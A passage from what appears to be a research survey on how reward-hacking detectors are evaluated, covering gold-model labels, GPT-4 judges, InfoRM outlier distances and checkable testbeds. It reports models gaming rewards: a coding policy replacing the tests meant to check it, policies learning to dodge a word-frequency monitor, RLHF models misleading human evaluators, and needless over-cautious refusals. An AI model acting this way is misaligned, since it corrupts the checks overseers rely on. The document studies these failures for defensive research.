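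Errors that the gold model shares with the proxy can change which detector scores higher in a test. Suppose a policy writes 100 responses, of which 20 are padded, 10 are garbled and 70 are acceptable. The proxy overrates both kinds of bad response, but the gold model also overrates the padded ones, so it labels only the garbled ones as exploits. One detector flags the padded responses and another flags the garbled ones. With gold labels, the padding detector has an AUROC of 0.39 and the garbling detector has 1.00. With correct labels, they have 0.83 and 0.67. An ensemble-based detector whose members all overrate padding could benefit in practice, because it would miss padded responses that a gold model with the same bias also fails to label as exploits.

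### What clean labels leave out

A gold model gives the same response the same score every time, whereas human annotators contradict one another and themselves, which makes their preferences harder for a proxy to learn. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this difference matters, using both humans and language models to compare an SFT model's answers. The simplest simulated annotator was GPT-4 with a single prompt. A more elaborate version used 13 annotators, made from three language models with different prompts, and reversed 25% of their verdicts at random.

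One annotation differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy simulated pool and only 10% for the single GPT-4 annotator. When policies were trained on human or noisy simulated feedback, win rates rose and then fell. With the single GPT-4 annotator, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the results with people. A researcher who used only the single GPT-4 annotator's labels would have concluded that it was safe to optimise much longer.

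Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation even with proxies that learned from noiseless gold labels. But Dubois and colleagues' results suggest that clean labels can delay or hide the decline in gold reward, which is a good reason to add noise, as Coste and colleagues and the InfoRM simulation did. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, 15% noise lowered the final gold reward of every method.

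Random noise reproduces only some of the flaws in human labels. If the gold model prefers response A to response B with probability $p$, and the experimenter reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, the training data favour A with probability

$$p' = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

With 25% reversals, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.7 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.55. The noise makes learning slower and less certain, but with enough data the proxy would still learn the same ranking, because both probabilities remain above one half.

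People also make systematic errors, which more data does not remove. If annotators don't check references, for example, the labels will favour confident answers with invented sources. A gold model may have learned such a bias from its own human comparisons, but it then passes the bias to the proxy and also applies it when scoring the policy, so the experiment treats the bias as part of true quality.

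An experimenter could get around this by adding a known bias to the training labels only. For example, they could add half a point per hundred words to the gold scores before each comparison, train the proxy on the resulting labels, and then judge the policy by the unmodified gold scores. Padding would then be an exploit with a known cause. However, the experimenter has to choose the bias, and a detector that catches padding may miss exploits of the biases that real annotators introduce.

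### Checks against human ratings

The main result of the gold-model experiments, that quality rises and then falls, holds outside the simulation. The same pattern appears in two sets of measurements of whole policies, the human ratings that Stiennon and colleagues collected and AlpacaFarm's results with human feedback.

In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues ranked training methods once with simulated feedback and evaluation and once with human feedback and evaluation. The rank correlation was 0.98, or 0.94 without existing models such as GPT-4 that they had not trained themselves. This is strong evidence that a simulation can identify the better method, although some of the methods performed very differently and were therefore easy to rank.

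A less prominent result in the same paper is more relevant to gold labels. Dubois and colleagues had people compare answers from a PPO policy, trained on simulated feedback, with answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

| Policy | Win rate, simulated evaluation | Win rate, human evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 37% | 44% |
| PPO with simulated feedback | 47% | 43% |
| PPO with human feedback | – | 55% |

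Simulated annotators rated the policy 10 points better after PPO with simulated feedback, but people found no improvement. The same pool of simulated annotators had supplied both the training labels (with added noise) and the evaluation, as a gold model does in a gold-model experiment. The policy seems to have learned those annotators' preferences, including some that people don't share. So the simulation ranked the methods well but was wrong about whether this policy had improved.

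*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* includes an experiment it calls non-synthetic, which has no gold model. The experiment trains a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the public preference dataset UltraFeedback, optimises policies against that model, and uses GPT-4o to compare checkpoints. The paper describes this as human evaluation, but GPT-4o is emulating human judges. UltraFeedback's preferences also came from an earlier GPT-4 model, so the judge may share errors with the source of the training labels.

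Ordinary PPO won 51% of comparisons with the initial model after 79 steps and 47% after 158. The paper calls this a severe decline, but it could easily be chance, because the published win rates look like counts out of about 252 prompts, which would give each a standard error of about 3 points. The result is clearer for the paper's own method, BSPO, which discourages tokens that are extremely improbable under the reward model's training data. Its win rate rose from 58% to 62%. This supports the method but provides little evidence about whether gold models agree with people.

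### Being right about an average and about one response

The main reasons to use a gold model are practical. Dubois and colleagues paid about \$300 per thousand human comparisons. At that price, one comparison for each of the 12.5 million responses in Coste and colleagues' best-of-$n$ experiment would have cost \$3.75 million, whereas generating and scoring them took about 700 GPU hours. A gold model can also label every checkpoint of every run, so researchers can repeat an experiment with new seeds or change one setting at a time. These advantages justify using a gold model for questions about average quality, such as whether a larger proxy delays overoptimisation.

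An evaluator can misjudge many individual comparisons and still rank policies correctly when its judgements are averaged. The simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm agreed with the majority of three people on only 65% of comparisons, about the same as a fourth person (66%), yet they ranked the methods in almost the same order as people did. Suppose people prefer one policy to a baseline 60% of the time and another 50% of the time. An evaluator that reverses 35% of these preferences at random would report 53% and 50%, a smaller difference, but with enough prompts it would still rank the two policies correctly.

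A detector test uses the individual labels. Adding more prompts makes the average more precise but doesn't make the individual labels more accurate. If the label errors are random, they lower a good detector's AUROC towards 0.5. If they depend on the kind of response, as when the gold model scores padded responses too highly, they can rank the wrong detector first. Neither the 0.98 rank correlation nor the human-rated curve rules this out.

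Human judgement is a limited standard for single responses because people often disagree about which response is better. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Even a perfect gold reward model would therefore often disagree with any one person, so it makes more sense to check its labels against the majority of several people.

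This check can be small. A researcher could take 500 responses from a late checkpoint, pair each with an SFT response to the same prompt, and have three people judge each pair. At AlpacaFarm's prices, this would cost about \$450. The researcher should then compute how often the gold model agrees with the majority, separately for responses that the detector flags and those it doesn't. Overall agreement could be good even if agreement is poor on the flagged responses, which are the only ones that determine the detector's measured precision.

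## Labels from language-model judges and human annotators

A researcher can have human annotators or a language model read the responses and mark the bad ones, instead of scoring every response with a gold model. The language model is cheaper. GPT-4 supplied nearly all the labels used to support the claim that InfoRM's latent-space distance detects reward hacking in policies trained on real human preferences.

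### How GPT-4 labelled the responses

For the 2025 version of InfoRM, Miao and colleagues trained policies from four language models: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. About half of the reinforcement learning prompts were ordinary requests for help, and the rest came from Anthropic's harmlessness collection. The researchers then compared responses from before and after reinforcement learning on fifteen datasets, including AlpacaFarm, TruthfulQA and PKU-SafeRLHF, giving 60 combinations of model and dataset.

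GPT-4 read one prompt and one response at a time. Its instructions described three faults, taken from earlier papers on reward hacking:

- *Redundancy:* the response repeats the same content over and over.
- *Over-caution:* it refuses a harmless request because of exaggerated concern about safety.
- *Deviation:* it strays far from what the user asked.

GPT-4 had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Invalid", and one fault was enough for a "Yes". One published example, a response to a question about weird Christmas traditions, describes the Krampus, Christmas Eve dinner and gingerbread houses, then wishes the user a wonderful holiday several times in slightly different words. Another correctly explains which soil suits a cactus, then gives unrequested instructions for moving a succulent outdoors. The first half of that answer is useful, but the yes-or-no label covers the whole response.

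These labels don't identify exploits exactly. GPT-4's input did not include the proxy reward, so a padded answer counts as hacked even if the reward model gave it a low score. The input also did not include the SFT model's answer to the same prompt, so the labels don't show whether reinforcement learning caused the fault.

Miao and colleagues applied the labels only to responses from the trained policies. SFT models can also repeat themselves or refuse harmless requests, but the plots show all SFT responses as one group. Labelling the SFT responses with the same instructions would have been a useful control. If faulty SFT responses lay close to the reference mean, the detector would be responding to some other effect of training, not to the faults.

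### What the distance plots show

Miao and colleagues report that, in all four models and all fifteen datasets, the responses GPT-4 marked as hacked have much larger Mahalanobis distances than the policy's other responses, which overlap with the SFT responses. In two-dimensional maps of the latent space, the hacked responses appear as separate groups outside the SFT cluster.

In InfoRM's latent space, Mahalanobis distance worked much better than the alternatives. Under Euclidean distance, the hacked responses overlap heavily with the rest, and under cosine distance, nearly all responses fall in a sharp peak near zero. This comparison covers only Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm. Another plot compares InfoRM with an ordinary reward model, in whose latent space the responses are more scattered and some outliers are not hacked. The claim that the pattern is specific to InfoRM rests on this plot, which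 doesn't include Mahalanobis distances.

Miao and colleagues present all of these results as plots, with no AUROC, precision or recall, and they don't report what share of responses GPT-4 marked as hacked. Plots can show that two groups differ, but they are a poor guide to how well a detector would perform when exploits are rare. A tail containing 3% of the normal responses is easy to overlook on a plot, but those responses can make up a large share of what the detector flags.

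The plots may also make the SFT responses look more compact than they are, because the mean and covariance used to compute the distance seem to be estimated from those same responses. With 128 coordinates and 500 reference responses, the reference responses have an average squared distance of about 128. New responses from the same SFT model would average about 173, assuming Gaussian codes. This average exceeds the cutoff of 168 for a p-value of 0.01, so the detector would flag more than half of the new responses as reward-hacked.

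This bias can't explain the gap between hacked and normal responses, since both kinds come from the trained policy, but it could inflate the outlier proportion. The proportion stays low early in training, which suggests that the reference sets were large enough or that the additional mapping of the codes left fewer coordinates. Plotting the distances of held-out SFT responses would show whether the bias inflates the proportion.

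Mahalanobis distance separates the hacked responses from the SFT responses, but under Euclidean distance they overlap. The two distances from the mean would rank responses identically if SFT codes varied equally in all directions, so the separation must depend on directions in which SFT responses vary little. Small samples tend to underestimate the variance in those directions, which is another reason for care.

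Miao and colleagues also track the outlier proportion during training. For policies trained against an ordinary reward model, it starts low and then rises sharply. They note that the rise coincides with the appearance of outliers in maps of the latent space, but this adds little evidence because the proportion and the maps both come from the same codes.

### How well the labels agree with people

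The only human check on these labels comes from the 2025 paper on energy loss, where Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label hacked responses in dialogue. They drew 200 random cases from AlpacaFarm and 200 from the Reddit summarisation data. Two annotators with experience in alignment research checked the cases for hacking as the paper describes it, and reconsidered any disagreements until they reached a consensus.

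On dialogue, the annotators' consensus agreed with GPT-4 in 195 of 200 cases (97.5%). On summaries, it agreed with labels from InfoRM in 190 of 200 (95%). These rates are high, but they are hard to interpret without the number of hacked responses in each sample. If only 10 of the 200 summaries were hacked, a labeller that never marked a summary as hacked would also agree with the annotators 95% of the time. The table gives the lowest recall compatible with each agreement rate, which occurs if every disagreement is a hacked response that the labeller missed.

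| Hacked responses among the 200 | Lowest recall with 97.5% agreement | Lowest recall with 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0% |
| 20 | 75% | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | 80% |
| 100 | 95% | 90% |

Random sampling therefore suits this check only if hacking is common. A better sample would include many responses that the labeller marked and many that it didn't, with a separate agreement rate reported for each group.

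It would also help to know how often the annotators agreed with each other before they discussed the cases, but the paper gives only their consensus. They may well have agreed more often than labellers do when ranking responses, because deciding whether a response repeats itself or refuses a harmless request is probably easier than deciding which of two responses is better. The annotators looked for the same faults as GPT-4, so the check shows that GPT-4 applies its list of faults much as people would, but not whether the list is complete.

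It also doesn't transfer fully to the InfoRM experiments. GPT-4's instructions in the two papers name the same three faults but word them differently. Under the energy-loss version, refusing an unacceptable request never counts as hacking, however strong the refusal. The InfoRM version only limits over-caution to general queries that don't directly concern security. This difference matters most on harmful or borderline requests, where Miao and colleagues found hacking more common. The human check on dialogue covered only AlpacaFarm.

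The 95% for summaries is still the most direct figure available for InfoRM as a detector, because it compares InfoRM's labels for individual responses with human judgement. Miao and colleagues don't say how they turned InfoRM's codes into yes-or-no labels, so it isn't clear whether the figure applies to the later paper's Mahalanobis threshold. The annotators counted a summary as hacked if it was not concise, included irrelevant information or merely repeated the original post. Long summaries are more likely to have any of these faults, so a detector that only counted words might also have done well, but neither paper reports such a baseline.

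### Three circles in the evidence

A label source can test a detector only if it is independent of that detector. The InfoRM and energy-loss papers do not always establish this independence.

The first case of circular evaluation concerns summaries. Miao and colleagues wanted to show that hacked responses have a high energy loss inside the policy. They used GPT-4's labels for dialogue, but found that GPT-4 could not identify hacking in summaries precisely from simple instructions, so for summaries they treated InfoRM's outliers as the hacked responses. The resulting plots show that energy loss is high where InfoRM finds outliers. Both measurements are taken inside language models, and they could agree because both respond to hacking or because both respond to length. The human check on 200 summaries partly reduces this circularity, to the extent that its 95% agreement reflects hacked summaries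 that InfoRM found.

Both papers also compare their own method with reward-model ensembles and with WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. Citing budget constraints, they judge these comparisons by the number of outliers in InfoRM's latent space instead of by GPT-4's labels. The competing methods produced more outliers than the papers' own methods, and the papers infer that the competing methods allow more hacking.

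This inference is especially doubtful in the InfoRM paper, because the paper trains its own policy against InfoRM. If that policy exploits a difference that InfoRM's encoder discards, as in the earlier example of invented references, the exploit produces no outliers among InfoRM's codes. A policy trained against an ensemble exploits the ensemble's flaws, and InfoRM may well encode those. So the InfoRM policy could show fewer outliers even if both policies produced the same number of exploits. The energy-loss paper has less of this problem when it trains a policy against an ordinary reward model with a penalty on energy loss, because that training doesn't use InfoRM's codes.

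The third argument is the most circular. Miao and colleagues trained some policies with a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance and reported that these policies produced a low proportion of outliers, which they took as confirmation that the penalty reduces reward hacking. But a policy trained to keep this distance small should produce few distant responses whether or not it still exploits the reward model.

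In an invented example, a policy writes 100 exploits per 1,000 responses before the penalty, 80 of them distant and 20 with familiar codes. After training with the penalty, it writes 60 exploits per 1,000 responses, all with familiar codes. If no other responses are distant, the outlier proportion falls from 8% to zero, while the number of exploits falls by only 40%. The detector can't find any of the remaining exploits, because the penalty removed the kind it could detect. A detector that is also used as a training penalty therefore needs a new test, with independent labels, on the policy trained with that penalty.

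### Evidence that does not use the distance

The case for the Mahalanobis distance also rests on comparisons between policies. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the better of two responses from different policies, without a list of faults. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, to reduce any preference for the first or second position. These comparisons don't use InfoRM's codes, so they can test whether penalising the distance improves a policy.

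The table gives the win rate minus the loss rate, in percentage points, for the policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty. Its opponents are also trained with InfoRM, either without a penalty or with the usual KL penalty.

| Model | No penalty, helpful prompts | No penalty, harmless prompts | KL penalty, helpful prompts | KL penalty, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.0 | 22.9 | 44.0 | 5.8 |
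| Llama3-8B | 5.0 | 25.7 | 45.6 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1 | 21.7 | 34.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4 | 15.2 | 34.2 | 4.1 |

("Harmless prompts" are those from Anthropic's harmlessness collection.)

On harmless prompts, InfoRM without a penalty still showed signs of hacking late in training, and the distance penalty helped a lot. The KL penalty was almost as good on these prompts, so much of the benefit could come simply from holding the policy back. But the KL penalty did badly on helpful prompts, presumably because it also prevented useful changes. The distance penalty didn't have this problem. It seems to have restrained the policy mainly where needed, as one would expect if harmful changes tend to increase the distance more than useful ones do.

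A further experiment used twice as many helpful as harmless prompts in reinforcement learning to make hacking less likely. The advantage over InfoRM without a penalty was only 8.7 points on harmless prompts and 2.3 on helpful ones. This also fits the view that the penalty works by reducing hacking.

Some independent evidence supports using the outlier proportion to detect when a training run as a whole is going wrong. For policies trained against an ordinary reward model, both the proportion and the rate at which GPT-4 prefers the SFT model's responses rise late in training. Miao and colleagues used the proportion to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. The resulting policy had a better win rate against the SFT model than one trained to the end, and also beat a policy trained with a KL penalty. Many stopping rules will help if quality declines late in every run, but they don't compare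 theirs with simpler ones, such as stopping after a fixed number of steps or when responses reach a certain length.

Length is a serious competing explanation here. Policies trained against the ordinary reward model wrote much longer responses than those trained against InfoRM, and adding the distance penalty shortened responses further. Length can't be the whole explanation, because in the energy-loss paper a policy trained with a length penalty still declined late in training. Miao and colleagues attribute this to faults such as excessive caution, which a length penalty doesn't prevent. But nobody has shown how much information the distance adds beyond a word count.

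The energy-loss paper repeated a few of its GPT-4 comparisons with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two human experts as judges. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 preferred the policy with the energy-loss penalty in 51% of cases and the policy with a KL penalty in 20%. The figures were 50% and 23% for Claude, and 49% and 19% for the human experts. The average difference between these policies was therefore about the same whether GPT-4 or people judged them, but these figures don't show how often GPT-4 was right about a single pair.

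Miao and colleagues could have used the same comparisons to calculate an AUROC for their detector. GPT-4 had already compared policy responses with SFT responses at successive stages of training, and InfoRM could supply a distance and a proxy reward for each policy response. They could have labelled a response an exploit if it had a high proxy reward but lost to the SFT response, without needing a list of faults. They would have needed to calculate the AUROC separately at each checkpoint to avoid confusing hacking with training time.

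### Faults that are not on the list

Labels from a judge with a list of known faults can show whether a detector finds those faults, but not whether it finds new ones. The judge labels a response with an unlisted fault as normal, so a detector that flags the response is scored as raising a false alarm, and one that misses the fault is scored as correct.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses, of which 40 are padded, off-topic or over-cautious, 60 contain invented references, and 900 are acceptable. Detector A flags only the 40 with listed faults, while Detector B flags exactly the 100 bad responses.

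| Detector | Recall with list labels | Precision with list labels | True recall | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

B is perfect and A misses most of the exploits, but according to the labels, A is perfect and most of B's flags are wrong. Using more responses or a more accurate judge would not change this result, because the judge has already applied the list without error.

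The omission matters because a main reason to use a novelty detector is to find faults that nobody has thought of. Developers who need to find only the three listed faults can have GPT-4 look for them directly. A cheap detector could still save the cost of calling GPT-4 on every response, but that is a more modest purpose than discovering unknown exploits.

Real policies have faults outside the list. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues found news summaries that leave out numbers. Such summaries are not repetitive, off-topic or refusals. They also meet the standard that annotators applied to summaries in the energy-loss paper, because they are concise, relevant and not copies of the original. Flattery and confident false statements can also pass all three criteria.

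One remedy is to ask the judge which of two responses is better and why, then derive the list of faults from the answers. This finds only faults the judge can notice. GPT-4 can detect repetition from the text alone, but it would have to look up a reference to tell that it was invented. Another remedy is to withhold some of the listed faults while designing the detector. For example, a researcher could choose the detector's layer, mapping and threshold using only padded and off-topic responses, then test it on over-cautious ones. This would show whether the detector generalises to a fault not used in its design, although all three faults would still be kinds that people already know.

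### Human evaluators after training

Human annotators don't need a list, and they can look things up if they have time. But human preferences determine what the reward model rewards, so a policy trained on it may learn to write answers that people accept, whether or not the answers are correct. This problem gets worse as training continues.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave human evaluators between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether each of a language model's answers was correct. Some answers were to questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset, and others were solutions to programming problems from the APPS dataset. Both datasets have known correct answers, so the researchers could measure the evaluators' errors.

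Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the models' answers more convincing to the evaluators but no more correct. The share of wrong answers the evaluators accepted as right (their false-positive rate) rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

Human labels can hide the change that a detector should report. Suppose human evaluators catch 60% of a policy's bad responses early in training and 36% later. If the number of bad responses per 1,000 rises from 50 to 80, the evaluators mark 30 at the early checkpoint and 29 at the later one, so they see no deterioration. A detector that correctly flagged more responses at the later checkpoint would appear to have become less precise when scored against these labels.

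This is more harmful than random labelling mistakes, because training favours the responses that evaluators wrongly accept. Having several people judge each response helps only if they make different mistakes. If the same persuasive error convinces most of them, the majority label will be wrong. Giving annotators more time, or access to sources and program tests, is more likely to help.

The time limits affect how far the result extends. The annotators in the energy-loss paper were experts who discussed their disagreements. They were looking for padding, needless refusals and irrelevant text, which are hard to disguise, so they probably missed few cases. Annotators with limited time are more likely to miss errors that take work to find, such as a false claim in a plausible argument or a program that fails on unusual inputs.

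Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect misleading answers from a model's internal activations. Probes had worked well on models that researchers had deliberately trained to mislead, but failed on the misleading answers that ordinary reinforcement learning produced. Unlike a probe, a Mahalanobis detector needs only familiar text and no labelled failures, so the result isn't direct evidence against InfoRM. It does show that a detector can succeed on deliberately induced errors and fail on those that arise during normal training. Wen and colleagues could establish this only because they knew which answers were wrong.

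## Tests on tasks where exploits can be checked

On some tasks, a program can determine an output's true quality, which judges and annotators have to estimate. It can run code on hidden tests, compare an answer with the known solution, or compute the true reward in a simulation. These labels take few resources to produce, and persuasive writing can't distort them.

### Detecting policies that have gone wrong

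The earliest benchmark of this kind involves no text. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies in simulations that had both a true reward and a flawed proxy. In one, the policy controls some of the cars joining a motorway. The true reward favours short commutes, while the proxy favours high average speed. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck.

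In the detection task, Polynomaly, a detector receives one trusted policy with acceptable reward and must identify which of 10 to 23 others are problematic. One of the researchers labelled each policy by comparing its true reward with those of the others, and the benchmark leaves out ambiguous policies. The baselines are novelty detectors for behaviour. As the unknown policy acts, they compare the probabilities that it and the trusted policy assign to each action in the same situation, using either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. Both measures are zero when the probabilities are identical. The score is either the mean or the range of these differences over the run.

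| Task | Policies (problematic) | AUROC, mean Jensen–Shannon | AUROC, mean Hellinger | AUROC, range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights in the proxy | 10 (7) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the junction | 16 (9) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights in the proxy | 12 (9) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
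| COVID rules, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Every detector has an AUROC below 0.60 on at least one task. The first task has only 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so reversing one pair changes the AUROC by almost 0.05. Network size may explain part of the result, because the trusted policies were small or medium-sized and the larger networks were more likely to be problematic. Ranking the policies by number of parameters would have been a useful baseline.

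Like Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, Polynomaly's labels apply to whole policies and don't show which actions were bad.

### Exploitation or harmless change

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) describes a small exploratory study, with one random seed, of how a developer who knows that training has changed a policy can tell whether the change is harmful. A language model with half a billion parameters plays Wordle, a word-guessing game, with 156 possible words. The proxy rewards the coloured tiles that a guess earns, while the true score rewards solving the game quickly, so a policy can exploit the proxy by collecting tiles instead of finishing.

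The experimenter initially failed to produce a policy that did this in seven attempts with reinforcement learning, including one without a KL penalty. In the early attempts, exploiting the proxy earned 0.03 to 0.04 more than normal play, and some of the policies got better at Wordle instead. A later version raised the difference to about 1.2. Tile collecting then appeared during training but had disappeared by the final checkpoint.

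The experimenter eventually trained policies to imitate a scripted tile collector. One passed the acceptance test but was withdrawn after failing a replication. The strongest solved 64.5% of its games, compared with 53.0% for the model it started from, but its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because that score also counts speed.

The study then asked whether logs of a faithful policy's games could expose the exploiting policies. A standard method estimates how a new policy would perform by reweighting the logged games. Each game gets the weight

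$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $a_t$ is the move made in situation $s_t$. If the new policy prefers moves that the logging policy rarely made, a few games carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size, as a share of the $N$ logged games, is $(\sum w)^2 / (N \sum w^2)$. It is 1 if all weights are equal and 0.001 if one game in 1,000 carries everything.

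This share was 0.00 for every exploiting policy that the experimenter evaluated, but it was only 0.03 for the best of the harmlessly improved policies, which was also too low for a reliable estimate. The experimenter then compared the exploiting policies with a harmless one whose weights varied just as much. None of six diagnostics passed a predetermined test of whether they responded specifically to exploitation. They detected novelty, meaning how far a policy had moved, and did not distinguish exploitation from benign novelty.

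A simpler measure, the share of a policy's moves to which the logging policy gives only its minimum probability, looked more promising. It was at most 5% for harmless policies, 12% for a policy that was merely bad, and 15–16% for the exploiting ones. The experimenter calls this a candidate pattern because the study included no exploiting policy that uses familiar moves and no harmless one with unusual preferences. The exploiting policies may also have made unusual moves because they imitated a script.

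### Wrong answers to maths problems

Maths problems give a label for each response. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer each problem up to 512 times and used a learned reward model to choose among the answers. They also trained a small network to predict the reward model's hidden state, using ordinary responses from the same language model. The network predicts poorly on responses unlike these, so its squared error $\alpha$ can serve as a novelty score. Their method, called caution, selects the response with the highest value of

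$$\hat{r}(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The known solutions then show whether the chosen answer was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the reward model's choices were right 79.3% of the time at the best value of $n$ but only 71.5% at $n = 512$. The table gives the accuracy at $n = 512$ for GSM8K and two harder sets.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
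|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Novelty score alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

Choosing the most typical response, regardless of its reward, beat the reward model on all three sets, even though the small network was trained only on GSM8K. Adding the reward made the choices worse on the two harder sets. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation across a training run, because the score had to separate good from bad responses to the same problem. When Yu and colleagues had the small network predict a random network's output instead of the reward model's hidden state, the best accuracy at $n = 512$ on GSM8K fell from 81.0% to 74.9%.

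The success may not come from detecting exploits, though. Correct answers to a problem agree, while wrong ones can differ from one another, so a typical response is more likely to be correct whatever the reward model does. Taking the most common final answer relies on the same pattern and needs no detector. Answer format could also explain the success. If the checking program requires a particular form, it will mark some correct but oddly presented answers as wrong, and these will also look novel.

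A more direct test would use only the highest-reward response to each problem. At $n = 512$ on GSM8K, 28.5% of these responses are wrong. Since all the selected responses have high rewards, the wrong ones are close to being exploits, and the AUROC of $\alpha$ on this set would measure how well it detects them.

### A test that the policy can replace

Exploits are easier to recognise in an open-source coding environment from December 2025 than in arithmetic, where a wrong sum may just be a mistake. There, Qwen3-4B learned to solve LeetCode programming problems by reinforcement learning. A gap in the environment allowed a response to replace the function that was meant to test it. The experimenters counted a response as an exploit if it passed its own version of the test but failed the real ones.

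Before training, the model exploited the gap, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses. It found the gap within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run, and afterwards 79% of its responses to evaluation problems were exploits. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test. These exploits arose from ordinary optimisation, unlike those of the Wordle policies.

The experimenters then tried to prevent this with monitors that penalised suspicious responses during training. One monitor was a probe on the model's activations, trained on labelled exploits, and another was Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. The judge classified 67% of responses correctly in a test before training but only about 50% during training, although it still caught roughly 85–95% of exploits.

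With the probe as a penalty, the final policies produced no exploits. During those runs, the probe classified about 80% of responses correctly. Each run contained at most 3 exploits among about 51,000 responses, so nearly all of the probe's errors must have been false alarms. It flagged about one harmless response in five, and almost none of its flags were correct.

A more accurate monitor did worse. When the experimenters used the true labels but reversed 10% of them, one of three runs learned the exploit, and the average exploit rate was 15%. An exploit that the monitor caught earned a reward of 0.5, and one that it missed earned 3.5. With 10% missed, exploits earned on average

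$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

which is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, so training still favoured them. A penalty can therefore work despite many false alarms and fail because of a few misses. Its success says little about the precision of the detector behind it.

Monitor accuracy also fell by about 16 percentage points in the runs where exploitation became common. In one of these runs, responses became unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long responses. These runs were too few to establish that the policy had learned to evade the monitor.

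### Attempts and successes

In the LeetCode environment, a response that replaced the test and also solved the problem did not count as an exploit. How an exploit is defined can determine how good a detector looks. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 173,561 labelled trajectories, each a record of Qwen3-8B writing and revising a program over up to three turns. GPT-5.4 read the files and test results for most of them and decided whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as an altered test or a stored answer. A successful exploit also had to pass the visible tests and fail a hidden set. In a sample of 305, a human annotator helped by a language model agreed with 97% of the labels.

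On the test problems where the model could edit the tests, Jiang and colleagues found 2,478 trajectories that attempted a shortcut but only 333 successful exploits. A detector that flagged exactly those 2,478 attempts would have a precision of 13% if only successful exploits counted as true positives. A failed attempt earns no reward, so it isn't an exploit, but a developer would want to know about it because further training could make such attempts succeed.

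The choice of label strongly affected detectors that learn from examples. One activation monitor trained on successes had an AUROC of 0.99 for successes but 0.30 for attempts, so it usually ranked an attempt as less suspicious than an honest solution. In the training data with editable tests, 97% of attempts did not count as successes, and the monitor had in effect learned to treat them as honest solutions. The same type of monitor trained on attempts had an AUROC of 0.96 for attempts.

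The next table shows results on the full test set for detectors trained to find attempts. The AUROC is calculated between attempts and honest solutions to the same problem, then averaged over 239 problems, so a detector can't raise its score by recognising which problems are likely to lead to shortcuts.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as a judge, without training | 0.785 |
| Word frequencies | 0.953 |
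| 22 simple features of the final files | 0.985 |
| Activations while writing the code | 0.974–0.987 |
| Activations after an added question about honesty | 0.990–0.993 |
| Activations while writing, plus file features | 0.997 |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best combination found 99% of the attempts that took shortcuts, but these shortcuts were conspicuous. Where the model could edit the tests, it did so in 98% of attempts, and the judge that labelled the attempts was shown a comparison of the old and new tests. Simple file features were therefore almost enough to detect the shortcuts. The prompts also told the model to pass by any means. When the prompts didn't give that permission and the tests were protected, the model took shortcuts only about 1% of the time.

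Jiang and colleagues also used detectors as penalties in reinforcement learning, which changed the detectors' ranking. When the penalty came from a word-frequency detector, the policy learned to write shortcuts without the words that had given them away. By step 240, the detector's AUROC on the policy's own passing solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and it missed 339 of 344 shortcuts. An activation monitor not used in that training still flagged 96% of them. When used as a strong penalty, the activation monitor cut the share of shortcuts among passing solutions from 82–91% to 1–5% and remained accurate as the policy changed. A weak penalty from the same monitor made almost no difference.

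### Detection rates in other collections

Pooled collections test detectors on many kinds of exploit. *RH-Detect* tested six language models as judges, without further training, on 5,021 responses and trajectories. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. The four strongest judges with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two sources with long tool-use trajectories, MALT and TRACE, than on the other sources. Their recall was also about 25 to 28 points lower on those two. The sources differ in length, task and labelling method, so the cause isn't clear.

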